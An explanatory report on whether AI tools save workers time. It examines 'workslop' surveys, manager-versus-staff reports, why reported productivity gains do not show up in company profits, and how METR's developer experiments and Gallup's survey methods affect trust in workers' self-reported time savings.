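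Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,150 US desk workers in August and September 2025. Forty per cent had received workslop in the past month, and 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending it. Recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case, which could cancel out what an average AI user saves in a week.

However, most of those two hours would have been spent even without AI. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told Jacobs that each case took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. People had to deal with colleagues' confusing memos long before chatbots existed. The 20-minute figure is rough, because it depends on imagining how the same document would have turned out without AI.

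BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* estimates the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures match only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, which averages about $75 a month across all employees. If AI is responsible for 20 of the 116 minutes, it accounts for about $13 of that $75.

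In a later BetterUp survey, 55% of Canadian desk workers admitted sending workslop, about three times the share among US AI users in the first survey. A real difference that large is unlikely, so the gap is probably due largely to how the question was asked. BetterUp's *Workslop* lists overload and orders to use AI for everything among the causes. When a worker with too many tasks sends an unchecked draft, the recipient has to fix it and has less time to check their own work.

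In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who send AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them. Another asked colleagues to assume "I've already asked the AI" before answering a question with a chatbot's reply.

The Hubstaff poll suggests that such repairs are common. Fifty-three per cent of AI users received work needing substantial correction at least once a month, and 45% spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing colleagues' AI output. They would have done some of that reviewing anyway.

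### Why managers report shorter days

Managers seem more likely than other staff to say that AI has shortened their working day. Cawley reported in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (2 December 2026) that most ordinary workers did not share their bosses' view.

In April 2026, the research company Nielsen surveyed 1,701 directors and senior managers for monday.com, which sells work-management software. They worked in seven countries, at organisations with at least 500 employees. Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) reports that 43% of those in the UK said AI had shortened their working day, compared with 40% in the United States and 29% in France. Nielsen didn't survey other staff, so the results can't show how large the gap is between them and senior managers.

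There are good reasons to expect a difference between leaders and other workers. Leaders use AI more often, and 21% of leaders who use it describe its effect on their productivity as extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors, according to Kemp. AI also suits leaders' work. Ingham (2026) reported in *AI has cut daily working time* that 60% of the UK managers said it had cut the time they spent on administrative tasks such as emails and status updates. Directors can also usually leave once their work is done, whereas call-centre workers are given another call when they finish one.

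Managers' demands may also discourage their staff from leaving early. In the same survey, 83% of UK respondents said speed of output had become more important in evaluating employees. Employees judged on speed have good reason to spend a saved hour on the next task. Of the managers themselves, 44% in the UK and 52% in the United States said they were also spending more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output.

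### Do the savings reach the employer?

Employees report that AI improves their productivity much more often than companies report that it affects their profits. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had a positive effect on their productivity (17% said extremely positive), but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In August, the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share of companies seeing any effect on operating profit (revenue minus running costs) was unchanged at 37%.

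These findings are compatible because saving an employee's time doesn't by itself earn a company any money. Suppose 100 employees each save 53 minutes a week, the GenAI Adoption Tracker's average for all workers. Together they save about 88 hours a week, a little more than the hours of two full-time jobs. If the company keeps the same staff and sells the same amount, its wage bill and revenue don't change, but it now pays for AI subscriptions. Its profit therefore falls slightly, even though all 100 employees could truthfully report being more productive.

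If the company did turn those hours into lower costs, its profit could rise substantially. For example, a firm might have revenue of $10 million and costs of $9 million, including $4 million in wages. The tracker's saving of 2.2% of working hours would be worth $88,000 in wages, enough to raise profit by almost 9%. But the firm would have to employ fewer people or cut their hours to get it, and profits often change by that much for other reasons.

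#### Bottlenecks and later repairs

Speeding up one task may also leave the whole process as slow as before. Suppose a team of analysts writes 20 reports a week and their manager can review 20. With AI, the analysts write 30, but the manager still approves only 20. Clients receive no more reports than before, and the backlog grows by ten a week, until the company hires another reviewer or decides that some reports don't need review. Either would be a change in how the work gets done, which few of Gallup's respondents strongly agree has happened.

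*Queue & AI* (2026) models workflows in which AI speeds up the first draft but some errors get past the reviewer and need correcting later. If AI saves half an hour on each of ten reports, the writers save five hours. But if one report contains an error that takes four hours to fix after a client complains, the company saves only one hour, and the writers may never hear about the time spent on the correction. The paper therefore argues that adding up average savings on individual tasks can overstate what an organisation gains.

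#### Gains that go to customers

Competition can lead firms to pass the remaining benefit on to customers. If every accounting firm in a city can prepare tax returns faster, each may have to cut its fees or promise quicker service to keep its clients, and might earn no more than before. Jiang and colleagues found that in competitive markets, the gains from AI often go to customers or firms rather than workers.

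Another difference is that Gallup counts employees while McKinsey counts companies, so a company where two-thirds of staff save half an hour a week can still be among the 63% that report no effect on profit. In Gallup's survey, 90% of employees who use AI for seven or more purposes reported higher productivity, compared with 45% of those who use it for one or two. A company where a few employees use AI widely and many use it lightly may have plenty of satisfied staff but little change in profit.

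McKinsey's flat figure is still striking because frequent AI use, as Gallup measures it, rose by more than half in the year to mid-2026. If more use were enough to raise profits, the share of companies seeing an effect should have grown. However, the effect may have grown at companies that already saw one, which a count of companies would not show.

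## How far can workers' own reports of their time be trusted?

Workers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In one experiment, software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. With AI, they did spend a smaller share of their time writing code and searching. Gallup's frequent users may well be right, then, that they spend less time on such activities, even if they misjudge the total saving. The answer "no change" is harder to interpret because people may also choose it when they can't remember.

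### What a respondent has to remember

To answer a question such as "Since using AI, do you spend less, the same or more time writing?", a respondent has to decide what counts as writing, recall a typical week before AI, perhaps from more than three years ago, estimate a typical week now and compare the two. Writing time may also have changed for reasons other than AI, such as a new manager who wants fewer reports. Few people are likely to work through all this for one survey question. Many probably think of a recent task and answer from that.

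Memory errors matter most when the change is small. Suppose an employee's writing time fell from six hours a week to five, and each estimate could be off by up to 20%. The employee might remember anything from 4.8 to 7.2 hours and estimate the current figure at anything from 4 to 6, so an honest answer could be "less", "the same" or "more". If writing time had fallen to two hours, the current estimate would be between 1.6 and 2.4 hours, and the answer would always be "less".

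Some people struggle to describe even their current working time. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how they divided their time between activities. It flagged answers as impossible if they added up to at least 150% of working time even on the lowest reading. Such totals were by far the most common problem in the data, perhaps because some respondents counted the same hour under two activities.

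People seem to report their time more accurately when they do it soon after a task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, an earlier METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to finish each task and then report how long it had taken. The developers usually recorded their screens as well. For the same set of tasks, the researchers estimated AI's effect on completion time at 24% using the developers' reports and 25% using the recordings.

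That agreement suggests that AI did not distort the developers' timekeeping much. It doesn't prove that every report was accurate, since they could have overstated their time equally with and without AI. Gallup's respondents had no such log to consult.

### The developers who thought AI had made them faster

Although the developers' logs proved reliable, they badly misjudged how AI had affected their speed. The experiment ran from February to June 2025. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

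When AI was available, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude models of the time. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
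| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it took about 80. The margin of error for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even at the lower end, AI slowed the developers down when they believed it had sped them up.

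They could tell a long task from a short one, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect match). But they couldn't tell how AI changed the time a task took, perhaps because nobody did the same task both with and without it.

Some developers may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study ended, 69% kept using Cursor. Wasted time may be easy to forget, too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and when they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

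The screen recordings show how someone can spend less time on writing and searching without saving time overall. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time on coding and on reading or searching for information, and a larger share on prompting, waiting, reviewing and periods with no visible activity. For example, a task might take 50 minutes of coding, 20 of searching and 30 of other work without AI, but 40, 15 and 64 minutes with it. The developer would spend less time on both coding and searching, but the task would take 119 minutes instead of 100. A frequent AI user in this position could truthfully tell Gallup that writing and searching take less time, and still be wrong to conclude that AI saves time.

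The slowdown probably doesn't apply to most employees. Becker and colleagues studied experts working on large, mature projects averaging more than a million lines of code. AI seemed to slow them down most on the kinds of task they knew best. The misjudgement could be more widespread, but the direct evidence for it comes from only 16 people. METR knew of no other study that had compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

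### What METR's second experiment changed

By early 2026, AI was probably making developers like these faster. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment, in which 57 developers, including ten from the first, worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The margins of error run from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

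METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from joining. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

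*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, explores how much larger the speedup could be than METR's overall estimate of about 6%. It arrives at about 20%, but its author chose values that favor a large effect, to see how much the people and tasks missing from the experiment might matter.

Developers who say AI makes them faster are therefore more likely to be right than they were in early 2025. It is still unclear whether they have become better at estimating how much faster, because checking their estimates would require a reliable measurement of the speedup.

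AI agents also make time harder to report. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long the original task had taken. Similarly, an office worker might spend five minutes briefing an agent, answer email for half an hour while it drafts a report, and spend ten minutes correcting the draft. The report took 15 minutes of the worker's attention but 45 minutes from start to finish, and the worker could honestly give either figure.

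### Why frequent users are more likely to report savings

Frequent users' answers can overstate how often AI helps the people who try it, because those it helps are more likely to keep using it. The table shows 100 imaginary employees who try AI. Ten of them become frequent users even though it saves them no time, perhaps because their employer expects them to use it.

| | Become frequent users | Do not | Total |
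|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves them time | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| AI saves them no time | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Thirty of the 40 frequent users (75%) would report saving time, compared with 40% of everyone who tried AI. Lost time would be even harder to see. If AI slowed down 20 of the 100 employees, and only two of them became frequent users, then 5% of frequent users would report losing time, compared with 20% of everyone who tried it.

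Gallup presents its finding as one about frequent AI users, so none of this makes it wrong. But a manager who expects the same results from employees who rarely use AI will probably be disappointed.

The Northeastern survey gives a rough idea of how large this selection effect could be. In it, 73% of AI users reported saving at least an hour a week, but Lazer and colleagues did not count the 10% of workers who had tried AI only once or twice. If those workers are included and none of them saves an hour a week, the share falls to 60% (33 out of every 55 workers who have tried AI). Some of them may have only just started using AI, so the gap could narrow as they get used to it.

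In METR's second experiment, selection worked in the opposite direction, because some of the keenest AI users did not take part. In Gallup's survey, those people would count as frequent users. A survey of frequent users will therefore tend to show larger benefits than an experiment that asks people to give up AI for some of their work, even if everyone reports their time correctly.

### How the choice of answers affects the result

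In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup added "don't know" as a possible answer to its question about whether employees' organisations had adopted AI. Gallup warns that results from then on are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because people who weren't sure could now say so. For example, out of 100 employees, 40 might know that their employer has adopted AI, 30 might know that it hasn't, and 30 might not know either way. If those 30 have to choose and split evenly, 55% of employees say yes. If they can answer "don't know" instead, only 40% say yes, although nothing has changed at work. This can happen even with a large sample, such as the 23,068 employees Gallup surveyed that quarter, according to Kemp.

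A "no change" answer can hide uncertainty in the same way. Workers may choose it because their working time really is the same, or because they can't remember, have noticed only a small difference or never do the task. Suppose 40 out of 100 frequent users are sure their mental effort hasn't changed, and another 15 choose "no change" because they can't tell. Gallup could then report that a majority of frequent users noticed no change, even though only 40% were sure of it.

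Inaccurate self-reporting is probably a bigger problem for collaboration and mental effort than for searching and writing, which are easier to estimate. But it is unlikely to explain the whole result on collaboration. In the survey of open-source developers, over 90% of frequent users did not report attending fewer meetings, and meetings are fairly easy to count.

Averages can also hide changes. Afroz and colleagues combined the developers' answers into scores for five aspects of work, such as activity and collaboration. The median scores of both frequent and less frequent users were in the "no change" range for all five, even though more than half of frequent users reported completing more work items.

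Answers also depend on whether a survey asks about speed or value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew that developers had misjudged their speed before. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

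The answer options even affect who counts as a frequent user. When Gallup asks how often people use AI, the options include "a few times a week" and "a few times a month", but not "once a week", according to The Common Sense. Someone who uses AI every Monday has to round up or down, and Gallup counts them as a frequent user only if they round up to "a few times a week".

### How large is the margin of error?

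Gallup surveyed 21,648 adults between 5 and 19 August 2026, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, according to *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026). If the questions about working time were part of this survey, about 6,900 respondents (32%) were frequent users. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of at most about 1.2 percentage points (98 divided by the square root of 6,900).

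Weighting widens the margin of error because some people's answers count more than others'. For Gallup's February 2026 survey, the formula gives 0.64 points, but the published margin was 0.9, about 1.4 times as wide. The same adjustment gives a margin of about 1.7 points for frequent users in August. If 55% of them reported no change, the true share would probably be between 53% and 57%. For daily users, who are about half the group, the margin would be about 2.4 points.

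These margins cover only random variation in who was sampled. If 5% of frequent users chose "no change" when their time had actually fallen, the "no change" figure would be five points too high no matter how many people Gallup surveyed.

The formula also assumes random selection, so it doesn't apply to the Northeastern survey. Lazer and colleagues found respondents through PureSpectrum, an online supplier of survey participants. They set quotas in each state for race and ethnicity, age and gender, then weighted the answers by those traits, education and whether people lived in urban, suburban or rural areas. Results for the survey's 9,065 AI users would have a margin of error of about one point if those users were a simple random sample. But if AI users were 20% more likely than other workers to take part, 45% of the workers surveyed would be AI users when the true share was about 41%, however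 large the survey.

Gallup's low response rates can cause the same problem, but because it recruits people at random, its estimates of how many people give each answer are more reliable than an opt-in survey's. Random recruitment does not make respondents' memories more accurate, however.

### What self-reports do well

Surveys can cover every occupation, as well as activities that software doesn't record, such as a nurse writing notes by hand. Mental effort is even harder to measure without asking the worker.

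Despite its findings, METR considers surveys a useful complement to experiments because they are cheap, broad and easy to run. Their advantage over experiments may grow as AI spreads, since people who refuse to join a study that requires working without AI can still answer a survey.

Self-reports also sometimes agree with measurements. The developers' time logs matched their screen recordings, and Gallup's finding on collaboration fits the Copilot experiment, in which time spent in meetings did not change. METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than experiments. However, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better. Part of the difference may therefore reflect real gains from better tools rather than exaggeration.

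### A design that would do better

A better study would combine random recruitment, regular time diaries and randomly assigned access to AI. Nearly half of employees rarely or never use AI at work, so researchers could recruit people who hadn't started. With their employers' agreement, half would get an AI tool immediately and the other half six months later. People would probably accept a delay more readily than METR's developers accepted giving up a tool they relied on.

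Participants would fill in a diary on a few randomly chosen days each month, starting before anyone had the AI tool. They would record how they had spent the previous working day, with separate entries for searching, writing, prompting, checking and helping colleagues. Some could also share activity records for researchers to check the diaries against. The researchers would keep following people who stopped using AI, so the results would cover everyone who tried it.

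Current frequent users would need a separate experiment, because they already use AI. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. These could be expensive, since the median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, although METR regards this as weak evidence.

At the end of the six months, everyone would also report whether they were spending less, the same or more time on each activity than before. Half of them, chosen at random, would see "don't know" and "I don't do this" among the answers. Comparing the two halves would show how often people choose "no change" because they aren't sure. Comparing their answers with the diaries would show how many of the people who report spending less time on writing actually spent less.
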